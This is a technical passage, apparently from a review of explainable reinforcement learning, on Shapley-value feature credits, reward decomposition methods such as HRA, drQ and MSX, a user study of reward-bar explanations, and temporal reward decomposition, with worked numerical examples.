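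The prediction game correctly gives all nine squares zero credit, because the return never varies and so no square helps to predict it. In the outcome game, the opponent's two marks get the most credit, because the agent might not block if it couldn't see them. Reading the prediction credits as reasons for the agent's action would wrongly suggest that it had no reason to block.

The opposite mistake, crediting a feature that has no effect on behaviour, is also possible. The 2023 paper describes a grid where the best move is north in every cell. The action values for moving north are 8 in the two lower cells and 9 in the two upper ones. In a lower cell, the vertical coordinate gets a credit of −0.5 for the action value, because learning it lowers the estimate from the average of 8.5 to 8. Yet the agent goes north whether or not it knows the coordinate, so the coordinate doesn't affect its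 behaviour or return, and the outcome game correctly gives it zero.

Value credits and behaviour sometimes agree. In a dice game from the 2025 paper, the agent can re-roll either of two dice to try for a total of at least 10. A die gets negative credit for the predicted return exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. The agreement depends on the game, so it has to be checked against the policy in each case.

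Behaviour credits cannot replace outcome credits either. In one cell of another grid in the 2023 paper, the horizontal coordinate raises the probability of the best action more than the vertical one does, but the two contribute equally to the return because the horizontal coordinate also makes the worst action more likely.

### Credit for preferring one action to another

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, wanted credits that explain why an agent prefers one action to another. Their counterfactual Shapley values divide the gap between the best action a* and an alternative a:

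v(C) = Q_C(s,a*) − Q_C(s,a)

Here Q_C is the action value learned by an agent trained on only the features in C. A second version averages the gap over all actions, and other versions use the values of the states the actions lead to.

In the corner of a three-by-three grid where moving right is best, the row and column get credits of 3.2 and 7.8 for moving right, and 3.2 and 5.8 for the next-best move. Subtracting the second pair from the first leaves 0 for the row and 2 for the column. This matches the obvious explanation, since moving right changes only the column, whereas the credits for moving right, taken alone, suggest that the row matters too.

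The credits depend on which alternative the chosen action is compared with, even when the alternatives are equally bad. Moving up, left or down from the corner has the same value, but the credits in the comparison with moving down are −1.1 for the row and 3.1 for the column. They differ from the credits for the other two moves because Shi and colleagues here compare the values of the next states, and moving down leads to a different cell, while moving up or left leaves the agent where it is.

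Their results for Taxi, a game about picking up and delivering a passenger, are harder to interpret. When the best action is to drop the passenger off, the average credits add up to about −1.5. If the payoff for no features is zero, as is usual, they should add up to the average gap between the best action and the others, which can't be negative.

The method also requires training a separate agent for every subset of features. It therefore measures how useful the features are for learning the task, which may differ from how the original agent uses them. SVERL can avoid this because Shapley values are linear, so subtracting the behaviour credits for two actions gives the credits for the gap between their probabilities. At the first junction, the direction's credit is 0.25 for turning right and −0.25 for turning left, so it accounts for 0.5 of the gap, and the distance accounts for the other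 0.5.

### Learning the credits with neural networks

An exact calculation needs v(C) for every subset C of the features, and each v(C) is an average over the states. The computation for one explanation therefore grows in proportion to 2ⁿ × |S|, where n is the number of features and |S| the number of states. Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, and 36 features have about 69 billion. The 2025 paper treats a 4 × 4 Minesweeper board, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as close to the limit, and even there it estimates outcomes by simulating games.

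Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to approximate the results, a method they call FastSVERL. The first network receives a state with some features masked and learns to match the full policy:

loss = E |π(a|s) − π̂(a|s,C)|²

Many states look the same once some features are masked, so the network cannot match the policy in all of them. The output with the smallest squared error is the average of the policy's outputs over those states, which is what the conditional rule requires. A similar network handles value predictions.

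Outcomes are harder to explain because each combination of state and feature subset defines a slightly different policy whose return has to be estimated. FastSVERL uses one value network for all these policies, with the explained state and the known features as extra inputs. This network can learn from new episodes or from the agent's stored experience.

The last network outputs the credits for all features at once. It trains on random subsets of features, aiming to make the credits in each subset add up to the change in payoff that the subset produces:

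loss = E |v(C) − v(∅) − Σ φ̂ᵢ|², summing over the features i in C

With the right sampling weights for the subsets, the best solution gives the exact Shapley values. A final correction divides any remaining gap equally among the features, so the credits satisfy efficiency.

Beechey and Şimşek tested the method on a DQN agent in a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough for exact calculation. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the action probabilities, the outcomes and the outcome credits. Errors accumulated when one network trained on the output of another. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which would be large next to a behaviour credit of 0.25. Meeting this threshold would therefore not guarantee that the features are ranked correctly.

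In a grid of varying size, the number of training updates needed for the behaviour game grew roughly polynomially with the number of states and barely changed with the number of features. Larger versions of Mastermind are beyond exact calculation, so for these there is only the final training loss of the network that outputs the credits:

| Features | States (at least) | Behaviour | Prediction | Outcome |
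|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 0.0013 | 0.157 | 0.158 |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 0.0010 | 0.177 | 0.633 |
| 36 | 280 billion | 0.0019 | 0.170 | 0.757 |

Training took about 550,000 to 920,000 updates in every case, with no clear increase in the larger games. But the loss measures how well the last network fits the approximate payoffs from the earlier networks, and those payoffs may be wrong. The outcome loss also rises almost fivefold, perhaps partly because the larger games allow more guesses and so a wider range of returns.

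In one position from the largest game, the credits looked sensible. Most of the credit went to the agent's second, third and fourth guesses, which were enough to show that the code contained one B and three Cs. The unused rows and the first guess, which had become redundant, received almost none.

Beechey and Şimşek also tried training the explanations alongside the agent. When the explanation networks had one or two updates per policy update, their error spiked as the agent's play improved sharply. With 10 or 50 updates, the error stayed fairly low. Without new episodes, FastSVERL can train on the agent's old experience, giving more weight to actions that the final policy favours. This reduced the error, but not to the level reached with fresh data.

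Another variant drops the first network and replaces each average with a single randomly drawn state that matches the known features. In the small game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as using exact payoffs. The method requires drawing matching states, which is easy with 53 states and much harder with billions.

Another way to reduce the computation is to explain fewer features. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) compresses Atari screens into 16 learned features and calculates credits for those. But the features have no obvious meaning. Knowing that feature 13 influenced a move in Ms. Pac-Man does not reveal what on the screen mattered, so the features need explaining too.

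### What the credits depend on

Because the conditional rule averages over the states an agent visits, the credits can change even if the policy does not. Suppose the signs, the policy and the best routes stayed the same, but only one trip in nine began at the first junction and the rest began at the second. The first junction would then account for a tenth of visits, and the car would turn right only 10% of the time on average. Each feature's credit for the right turn at the first junction would rise from 0.25 to 0.45. At the second junction, a car that knew neither feature would turn left 90% of the time, so each feature's outcome credit would fall from 2.5 to 0.5.

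This dependence also makes it hard to summarise a policy by averaging its credits. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's behaviour credits for any action average exactly zero over the states the agent visits, as do its prediction credits. In the road-sign example, the direction's credit for turning right is 0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. Outcome credits need not average zero, but the 2025 paper leaves open what their average would mean.

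Continuous states raise a more basic problem, because a robot moving at 3.172 metres per second may have no other recorded state with exactly that speed. Knowing any single feature then appears to determine the whole state, so the credit splits equally among all the features, whatever the policy does. Avoiding this requires a model of which states are likely given the known features. Beechey and Şimşek identify learning such a model as a major obstacle to using FastSVERL in continuous environments, because stored experience covers so few of the possible states.

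Credits can be misread even when they are accurate. In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues explained why a taxi's vertical coordinate contributed more to its performance than its horizontal one. Two years later, they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two. Their explanation had seemed plausible partly because it considered only some of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages over. In the 2025 paper, they warn that the credits are statistical contributions and do not reveal causal mechanisms.

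There is also no good evidence that the credits help people understand agents. Beechey and Şimşek ran no user studies of FastSVERL and call for them. Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out which move a decision tree would make in Ms. Pac-Man and to rate their trust in it. The tree is a readable copy of the agent's policy, trained on the agent's actions without the Shapley values, so the study did not test whether the credits were useful.

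## Splitting an action's value by type of reward

Reward decomposition divides an action's value among the kinds of reward the action is expected to bring, whereas Shapley values divide an agent's output among the features of its input. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, point out that when a racing agent swerves, you can't tell from the action value whether it did so to get closer to the goal or to avoid a crash, because one number covers both.

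Many reward functions are already sums of meaningful parts. The one OpenAI used to train agents for the game Dota 2 adds up more than ten types of reward, such as kills, deaths and net worth. An agent normally receives only the total, but reward decomposition gives it each part separately.

### Why the parts add up

Suppose the reward at every step is a sum over types c, so that r = Σ_c r_c. The action value for one type counts only the rewards of that type:

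Q_c(s,a) = E[Σ_t γᵗ r_c,t | start in s, take a, then follow π]

The total action value is then

Q(s,a) = E[Σ_t γᵗ Σ_c r_c,t] = Σ_c E[Σ_t γᵗ r_c,t] = Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

The middle step works because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This is true even if the types of reward are closely related, as when one reward always follows another. But every Q_c has to describe the same policy.

In the two-action example from earlier, B leads to a reward of 2 after two steps and has a value of 1.62. If that reward is a delivery payment of 3 minus a fuel cost of 1, the value splits into 2.43 for delivery and −0.81 for fuel. Action A earns 1 for a delivery and uses no fuel, so its value splits into 1 for delivery and 0 for fuel. B is therefore better by 1.43 on delivery and worse by 0.81 on fuel, which adds up to the gap of 0.62 between the two actions.

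### From faster learning to explanation

Researchers first split rewards to make learning easier. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) gave each type of reward to its own subagent, and an arbitrator chose the action with the highest total value across subagents. They found that the system reached the best policy if every subagent learned with SARSA, but not if each ran Q-learning on its own reward.

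van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, built the idea into a neural network with a separate output, or head, for each type. In one task, an agent collects five fruits from ten possible places on a grid. The total value depends on all the fruits at once, but the value of a single fruit depends only on where the agent is and whether that fruit is there, which is much easier to learn. Their hybrid reward architecture (HRA) clearly outperformed a DQN with an identical network, and a version for Ms. Pac-Man scored above human level.

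*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) used the split to explain decisions in programs that leave some choices to reinforcement learning. The programmer labels each reward with its type. A year later, Juozapaitis and colleagues showed that a method designed for fast learning can split the value into parts that give misleading explanations.

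### When the parts describe different futures

In HRA, each head learns by ordinary Q-learning on its own reward, so it moves towards

r_c + γ max_a′ Q_c(s′,a′)

The maximum is the problem, because each head assumes that the agent will next do whatever is best for that head's reward.

Suppose an agent stands between a gold bar worth 10 and a chest worth 15. Taking either ends the episode, while waiting earns nothing and leaves the agent where it is. Each head's value for waiting assumes that the agent will take that head's reward on the next step. With γ = 0.9, this value is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the gold head and 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 for the chest head. The sum is 22.5, more than the 15 for taking the chest now, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing. Each head's value is correct for an agent that seeks only that head's reward, but no agent can collect both.

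The fix is to choose the next action by its total value and then use that action for every part. Here the chest has the highest total, 15. The gold part of waiting becomes 0.9 × 0 = 0 and the chest part stays at 13.5, so waiting is worth 13.5 and the agent takes the chest.

| Next action used to value waiting | Gold part | Chest part | Total for waiting | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each part's own best (HRA) | 9 | 13.5 | 22.5 | Wait |
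| Best for the total | 0 | 13.5 | 13.5 | Chest |
| The one actually taken, with 10% random moves (SARSA) | 0.31 | 12.99 | 13.30 | Chest |

Juozapaitis and colleagues saw the same failure in Cliffworld, a small grid with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent walked into a wall until the episode ended. Its values included extra gold for every action that did not end the episode, although it would never have collected both the gold and the treasure. The grid was small enough to calculate the true values of each agent's policy. The parts learned by SARSA and the shared-action method were almost exactly right in the end, while HRA's remained far off.

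HRA's target generally does not lead to the best policy. Its designers knew this but accepted it because the target was easier to learn. They also tried valuing every part under a policy that moves at random. Those parts add up correctly, and this version of HRA did best in the fruit task. But an explanation based on them would describe the future of an agent that moves at random, not of the agent being explained.

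The SARSA row has a milder version of this problem. The 0.31 for gold comes entirely from random exploratory moves, which the agent stops making after training. Reducing exploration doesn't solve this, because comparing two actions requires accurate values for actions the agent would rarely choose, and it learns those values by trying the actions.

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the shared-action method decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ. They adapted it from an algorithm for teams of agents. It repeats four steps:

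1. In state s, take the action a with the highest total Σ_c Q_c(s,a), or occasionally a random action.
2. Observe the next state s′ and the reward r_c of each type.
3. Find the best next action for the total, a⁺ = argmax_a′ Σ_c Q_c(s′,a′).
4. For every type c, update Q_c(s,a) ← Q_c(s,a) + η[r_c + γQ_c(s′,a⁺) − Q_c(s,a)].

Adding up step 4 over all the types gives ordinary Q-learning on the total reward, so the standard proof that Q-learning finds the best policy still applies to the total. That proof does not cover the parts, because a⁺ keeps changing early in training, and so does the policy the parts are evaluated under. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that after a finite number of updates these changes no longer prevent convergence, and each part converges to its correct value under the best policy. Their proof covers agents that store their values in a table. It does not extend to drDQN,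 a version for neural networks, though drDQN did well in their tests.

### Comparing two actions

A reward difference explanation (RDX) subtracts the parts of one action's value from those of another:

Δ_c = Q_c(s,a₁) − Q_c(s,a₂)

A positive Δ_c means that a₁ has an advantage over a₂ on reward type c, and a negative one means a disadvantage. The foil, a₂, is explicit, and the differences add up to the total gap in value between the two actions. An RDX usually appears as a bar chart.

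With many reward types, the chart becomes hard to read. The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) keeps only the advantages needed to justify the choice. Let d be the total size of the disadvantages. Then

d = Σ |Δ_c| over all types with Δ_c < 0

MSX⁺ = the smallest set of types whose Δ_c add up to more than d

Adding the advantages from largest to smallest until the sum exceeds d gives this set. Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a set of disadvantages, MSX⁻, which shows why every advantage in MSX⁺ is necessary. It is the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs the advantages left in MSX⁺ after the smallest one is removed.

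Suppose the differences are +0.5, +0.3, +0.1, −0.6 and −0.1. The disadvantages total 0.7. The largest advantage, 0.5, is less than this, but the two largest sum to 0.8, so MSX⁺ contains those two. Without the 0.3, the disadvantage of 0.6 alone would outweigh the remaining 0.5, so MSX⁻ contains only that disadvantage. The explanation therefore uses three reward types instead of five.

Erwig and colleagues tested an earlier version of the MSX, without MSX⁻, on an agent that collects fruit on a grid where lightning may strike. Each fruit location was a reward type, and so was lightning. In one state the agent moved right rather than up. Four reward types favoured moving up, by 0.20 in total, but the three largest advantages of moving right, all from fruit, totalled 0.22, so those three were enough to explain the choice. Compared with moving left, an advantage of 0.14 from one fruit outweighed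 disadvantages of about 0.12. One reward type was enough for the vast majority of action pairs. This result is for one small domain, where rewards come from separate places.

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the Atari game Gopher, in which the player is a farmer protecting carrots from a gopher. In the version studied, hitting the gopher earns a reward of 0.8 and filling a hole earns 0.15. At one moment the agent preferred LEFT to LEFTFIRE, which combines the move with a strike.

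| Reward type | LEFT | LEFTFIRE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.882 | 0.486 | +0.396 |
| Ground (filling holes) | 0.683 | 0.730 | −0.047 |
| Total | 1.565 | 1.216 | +0.349 |

The only disadvantage is 0.047, from the ground type, and the gopher type's advantage of 0.396 outweighs it. MSX⁺ therefore contains only the gopher type, which is enough on its own to explain the choice. Without the gopher type, no advantage is left to outweigh the disadvantage, so MSX⁻ contains the ground type. The full MSX therefore includes both reward types and is no shorter than the RDX.

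Lu and colleagues also suggest that the agent was getting into position for a double reward when the gopher emerged. The numbers are consistent with this but don't establish it. The agent's estimate of future gopher rewards was higher after LEFT, and because a single hit earns 0.8, an estimate of 0.882 has to include more than one. But the split by type doesn't show which events the estimate was based on or when the hits would come, so some methods, such as the one in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025), also split the value by time.

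### What the parts have revealed

For people who build agents, this method may be most useful for revealing that an agent is pursuing something other than the intended reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents on Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land safely. Its reward function includes shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, such as a bonus for getting closer to the landing pad. Near the pad, where one would expect the penalty for crashing to matter most, the MSX consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and distance. This was typical of the agents' decisions.

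Separate values for each type of reward can also expose errors that the total would hide. A penalty can never have a positive value, yet HRA had learned large positive values for some penalties. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to Adam, a popular training algorithm, which produced small positive values early on. These values were then used in the targets for later updates and grew.

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to actor-critic agents. The critic learns one value per type of reward, and all of them use the next action that the actor picks, which avoids HRA's mistake. The base algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to prevent overestimation. Taking the lower estimate separately for each type was a related mistake that mixed parts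 from both critics and hurt performance. Taking every part from the critic with the lower total, and adding a method for handling conflicts between the types during training, restored performance.

Their agents choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to fire an engine, so there is no obvious second action to compare. They measure the influence of a type by removing it from the total and seeing how the direction of improvement changes:

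influence_c = λ ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋c‖

Here Q₋c is the total without type c, ∇ₐ is the gradient with respect to the action, and λ is a step size. The two totals differ only by the part for c, so with unweighted rewards the formula reduces to λ‖∇ₐQ_c‖, which measures how steeply that part changes with the action. A type that brings the same large reward whatever the agent does has a high value but no influence. The measure does not show direction, so two types that pull the action in opposite directions can both score high. In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards kept a large influence throughout training, which agrees with the earlier finding from a different algorithm and measure.

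MacGlashan and colleagues also used their findings to change training. A simulated walking robot had learned to stand still, and early in training the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward. When they started the penalty at a hundredth of its normal weight and raised it gradually, the robot made significantly more progress early on. This is better evidence than a plausible chart because the explanation predicted which change would help.

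### A study with 124 people

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether reward bars help people who know little about AI. They recruited 124 people, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. The agent had learned separate values for six reward types, which covered damaging or destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

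Each person saw the game with saliency maps, reward bars, both, or no explanation. At each decision they predicted the agent's choice before seeing the choice and its explanation, so the bars could help with a prediction only through what people had learned from earlier decisions. At the end they described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions to assess people's mental models of the agent, giving most of the marks for four basic ideas, such as that the agent maximises its score.

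People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps had significantly better mental models than those who saw neither (F = 8.369, p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement over the control group. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who saw reward bars scored higher than those who did not (F = 6.454, p = 0.012), and the evidence for saliency maps was weaker (F = 3.001, p = 0.086). People also learned different things from the two explanations. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximised its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen saliency maps.

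Better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. Accuracy depended heavily on the situation, and no group improved over time. At two decisions where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing, and everyone who saw only reward bars got one of them wrong. At another, 77% of people did not predict that the agent would attack an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting a friendly object. Of the 19 who got it right, 68% had seen reward bars. At four decisions, at least three-quarters of the control group were right without help.

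At three decisions, people who saw both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the control group had the highest. Some people tried to take account of everything they had seen, while people in the control group got the right answer with a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest object". At every decision, seeing both explanations added more time than the bars alone and the maps alone did put together. People who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 in total across the other three groups. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) call the combined explanation "far from a panacea" in their longer account of the study, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*.

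The reward bars also exposed what Anderson and colleagues call the agent's paranoia. The agent's predicted penalties for damaging friendly objects were large, even for actions that attacked enemies. Yet the trained agent never seemed to attack a friendly object unless it had no other option. Eight participants noticed the paranoia, and all of them had seen reward bars.

The cause was SARSA. During training the agent sometimes attacked at random, and its values included the harm from future random attacks, like the 0.31 for gold in the earlier table. The bars did show why the agent chose an action, since it chose by adding up these values, but they were wrong as a forecast of what would happen next, because the random attacks had stopped.

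### Who chooses the types

Van Seijen and colleagues note that a reward function can be split in infinitely many ways. The choice of split changes the explanation but not the agent's preferences. In the five-type example, merging the +0.3 and the −0.6 into one type gives differences of +0.5, +0.1, −0.3 and −0.1. The gap between the actions is still 0.2, but the +0.5 advantage now outweighs all the disadvantages by itself, and the largest disadvantage has halved. Very fine splits also have a drawback: *Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) found that more types need a larger network.

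The designer usually picks the reward types. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) does this for a simulated robot arm that has to pick up cubes, but not bowls, in order of colour. Each action is a point in the camera's view where the arm grasps, which is easier to explain than a small joint movement. One reward type scores the object's shape and the other its colour. The robot made the best possible choice about 91% of the time, compared with 88% for ordinary Q-learning, so splitting the reward did not make it worse.

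Lu and colleagues turned the values into bar charts, sentences made from templates, and conversations with ChatGPT. In one scene the robot chose a blue cube over a red one:

| Reward type | Blue cube | Red cube | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.557 | 0.017 | +0.540 |
| Shape | 0.516 | 0.745 | −0.229 |
| Total | 1.073 | 0.762 | +0.311 |

The prompt for ChatGPT misstated the shape difference as −0.279 and, in a comparison with another point, gave a difference of 0.09 the wrong sign. ChatGPT still correctly answered that colour had decided the choice. Both errors are easy to catch because the differences must add up to the gap between the totals, but a reader who sees only ChatGPT's answer cannot check this. The label "shape" is also unclear. Both objects are cubes and earn the same shape reward, so the 0.229 shape difference must come from something else, such as estimation error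 or the chance that the grasp fails.

A language model can also propose the reward types. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), it reads the code of the reward function, identifies meaningful components, and rewrites the code to return each one separately. The components must still add up to the original reward, which a programmer can test by running both versions.

The split can also be learned from experience. The Gopher values in the table above come from R-Mask, a method of this kind by Lu and colleagues. The agent receives only the total reward. For each reward type, one network learns a mask that hides some of the screen's features, and another predicts part of the reward from what is left. The predictions must add up to the actual reward. To prevent one prediction network from accounting for the whole reward, training also favours masks that keep little information and overlap little with one another.

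The parts are unnamed at first, so Lu and colleagues labelled the Gopher parts after training by checking what each one responded to. At a moment when the agent earned both rewards, the parts predicted 0.827 and 0.199, against true values of 0.8 and 0.15. To test the masks, they compared the actions the agent would choose from the masked screen and the full screen. These matched in about 85% of cases in Gopher but only 66% in Ms. Pac-Man, where the types of reward are harder to separate. Eating an energy pill makes it possible to eat ghosts, and the masks for the two were often alike.

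A toy task with a monster and a treasure allowed a direct check because the relevant features were known. The method given the true reward types learned to ignore the monster's position when valuing the treasure, but R-Mask did not fully learn this. Designers do not have to define learned reward types, but the labels for them are hypotheses about what each part represents.

### Changing the weights after training

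Saulières counts 31 works that explain an action by its expected outcome. Ten of them do so in terms of reward, mostly through reward decomposition. Several combine decomposition with other methods, and one line of work shows reward bars alongside summaries of the agent's policy. Much of the recent work on decomposition, though, uses the separate reward components to control or train agents.

Keane and colleagues put the parts to work in Coup, a card game in which players can lie about which cards they hold. Their agent learned separate values for winning, successfully challenging an opponent, successfully lying, and baiting an opponent into a mistaken challenge. It chose actions by a weighted sum:

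Q(s,a) = Σ_c m_c Q_c(s,a)

During training, winning had a weight of 1 and the other rewards had a weight of 0, so the agent learned their values without acting on them. The researchers then changed the weight on lying and played 5,000 games at each setting. With a weight of 1, up to 70% of the agent's actions were lies, and it won less often as the weight rose. With negative weights, lying fell almost to zero and the win rate barely changed.

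Changing the weight on the part called "lie" changed how much the agent lied, which is a more demanding test of the label than looking at a bar chart. The label is still approximate because the part estimates all future successful lies, so an honest action that leads to later lies also has a positive value.

MacGlashan and colleagues had already pointed out a limit of reweighting. The parts describe what will happen if the agent follows its old policy after the current action. With new weights the agent would follow a different policy, so the sum no longer gives the correct return, and only further training would show what the agent would learn to do. Keane and colleagues' proof for their method covers the weighted total used in training, not the parts with a weight of 0. The method worked anyway, which is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one game where a lie is easy to define.

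*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) uses the same principle to analyse matches. Its model learns how much of each tactically meaningful feature an action is likely to lead to, and keeps these estimates separate from the weights that turn them into a value. An analyst can then change the weights to see how the actions open to a player would rank under a different tactical preference. Since the estimates come from recorded matches, the new ranking assumes that everyone keeps playing as they did in the data.

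Other recent papers split the value to speed up learning, which was the original purpose. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) gives a robot's critic one head for completing the task and another for grasping, because each has a simpler target to learn than the combined reward. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) splits the value of a sequence of goals into one value per goal and adds them up, citing Juozapaitis and colleagues to justify the sum. Critics like these already contain the values that an RDX needs, though neither was designed for explanation.

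## Splitting an action's value by time and future state

Reward types show what an action's value consists of, but not when the rewards will arrive or which states the agent will pass through to earn them. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. The drone reaches the first coin after one step, and both the last coin and the chest after four. With γ = 0.95, the action values are

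Q(up) = 0.95⁴ × 4 = 3.26

Q(down) = 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ = 3.52

Both routes earn 4 points, and the drone flies down only because it collects the coins sooner that way. The two values show that down is slightly better, but not that the other route earns nothing until the end, which would matter to an operator who expects some flights to be cut short.

### Why the future cannot be read off the values

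Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that nobody can recover the expected future states from a trained agent's action values. In their example, the agent starts in s₀, where action a₀ leads to s₁ and action a₁ leads to s₂. A second action ends the episode with a reward of 1 or 2. Without discounting, the correct values are:

| State | Value of a₀ | Value of a₁ |
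|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 2 | 2 |
| s₁ | 2 | 1 |
| s₂ | 1 | 2 |

One of the two best routes goes through s₁ and the other through s₂. Both are worth 2, so the value of s₀ is not enough to predict which one the agent will take.

This proof depends on a tie between two routes, and someone who knew where each action leads could at least trace both. But the table does not contain that knowledge. If a₀ instead led from s₀ to s₂, and a₁ led to s₁, every number in the table would stay the same. Information about how the environment responds to actions has to come from somewhere else, such as a record made during training, a simulator or further experience.

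*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that a policy that performs well enough on a wide enough range of goals contains enough information to recover an approximate model of the environment's transitions. Values learned for a single reward function don't come with this guarantee. The theorem's error bound is also trivial for agents that can handle only the simplest goals.

### Recording the expected states during training

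Yau and colleagues' solution is to record the expected future while the agent learns. For every action value they also store a belief map, H(s,a), which has an entry for each pair of a state and an action. The entry estimates how often the agent will reach that pair after taking a in s, with later visits discounted. Whenever Q-learning updates an action value, the map gets a matching update:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η[r + γQ(s′,a⁺) − Q(s,a)]

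H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + η[1ₛₐ + γH(s′,a⁺) − H(s,a)]

Here a⁺ is the action with the highest value in s′, and 1ₛₐ is a map with a 1 for the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else.

In the earlier two-action example, where B leads to rewards of 0, 0 and 2, the map for B ends up with entries of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for the three steps. Multiplying each entry by that step's reward and adding the results gives 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, the value of B.

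Yau and colleagues prove that this sum equals the stored action value throughout training, provided that both start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action. They start equal, and each update keeps them equal because multiplying the map's update by the rewards gives the value's update. The map therefore matches the agent's values even while those values are still wrong.

The map is closely related to the older successor representation, which *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, describes as a value function that adds up visits to states instead of rewards. Researchers have mainly used the successor representation to help agents adapt when their tasks change. Yau and colleagues added the requirement that the map stay consistent with a particular learning agent's values, so that it explains them.

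In blackjack, an agent trained on a small, fixed set of stored experience tended to stop taking cards too early. Its map showed that it overestimated the chance of going bust if it took another card. Simulating its games would show the early stopping but not the reason for it. In Taxi, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two equally good routes, which is the ambiguity described in the proof.

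Belief maps take much more memory than action values. In Taxi, which has 500 states and 6 actions, a table of action values has 3,000 entries and a full set of maps has 9 million. Neural networks can approximate the maps, but they start with random weights, so the proof no longer applies. Yau and colleagues suggest recording concepts instead of states, such as whether a chess piece is pinned.

The maps also lose the order of events. An entry of 0.81 could mean that the agent is certain to visit the state in two steps, or that it has a 90% chance of visiting in one step.

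### A separate value for each step

Temporal reward decomposition (TRD), the method Towers and colleagues propose, keeps the timing but records only rewards. Splitting values by time was not new. The method in *Separating value functions across time-scales* (2019) uses short-term estimates to help train longer-term ones, and its ability to show the short term separately was a side benefit. TRD replaces each action value with N expected rewards and a remainder:

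Qᵢ(s,a) = E[γⁱrᵢ] for i = 0, 1, …, N − 1

Q_N(s,a) = E[γᴺr_N + γᴺ⁺¹r_N₊₁ + …]

These add up to Q(s,a) for the same reason that the values for separate reward types do. The proof separates one reward at a time from the total, N times, and leaves the rest together. With N = 4, the drone's two values become

up: [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26]

down: [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81]

The network needs N + 1 outputs for each action instead of one, and a new training target. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the target is

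target₀ = r

targetᵢ = γ × Qᵢ₋₁(s′,a⁺) for i = 1, …, N − 1

target_N = γ × [Q_N₋₁(s′,a⁺) + Q_N(s′,a⁺)]

A reward three steps away from s′ is four steps away from s, so every element moves along one place and is multiplied by γ. The last two elements are then added to form the new remainder. After the drone's first move down, its vector is [1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0]. Shifting this vector and multiplying it by 0.95 gives the vector shown above for moving down. As in drQ, a⁺ is the action with the highest total.

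The loss compares the prediction with the target element by element. Towers and colleagues found that training only the sum of the elements did not produce the right vector. This is unsurprising because [3.52, 0, 0, 0, 0] has the correct sum for moving down but puts all the coins at the first step.

To look further ahead without a larger network, each element can cover a group of w steps. Six groups of five steps cover 30 steps with 7 outputs per action instead of 31. With two groups of two steps, the drone's vectors become [0, 0, 3.26] and [0.95, 1.76, 0.81], and the second and third coins now share an element.

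### Retraining Atari agents

Towers and colleagues did not train their Atari agents from scratch. They started from trained DQN agents and used each as a teacher for a new agent with the larger output. The new agent learned from 1 million steps of the teacher's stored experience and then from 4 million steps of its own play, with an extra loss term that kept its policy close to the teacher's. Final scores with N = 25 and w = 1 were:

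| Game | Teacher | Retrained with TRD |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1324.0 | 1444.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2433.0 | 2756.0 |

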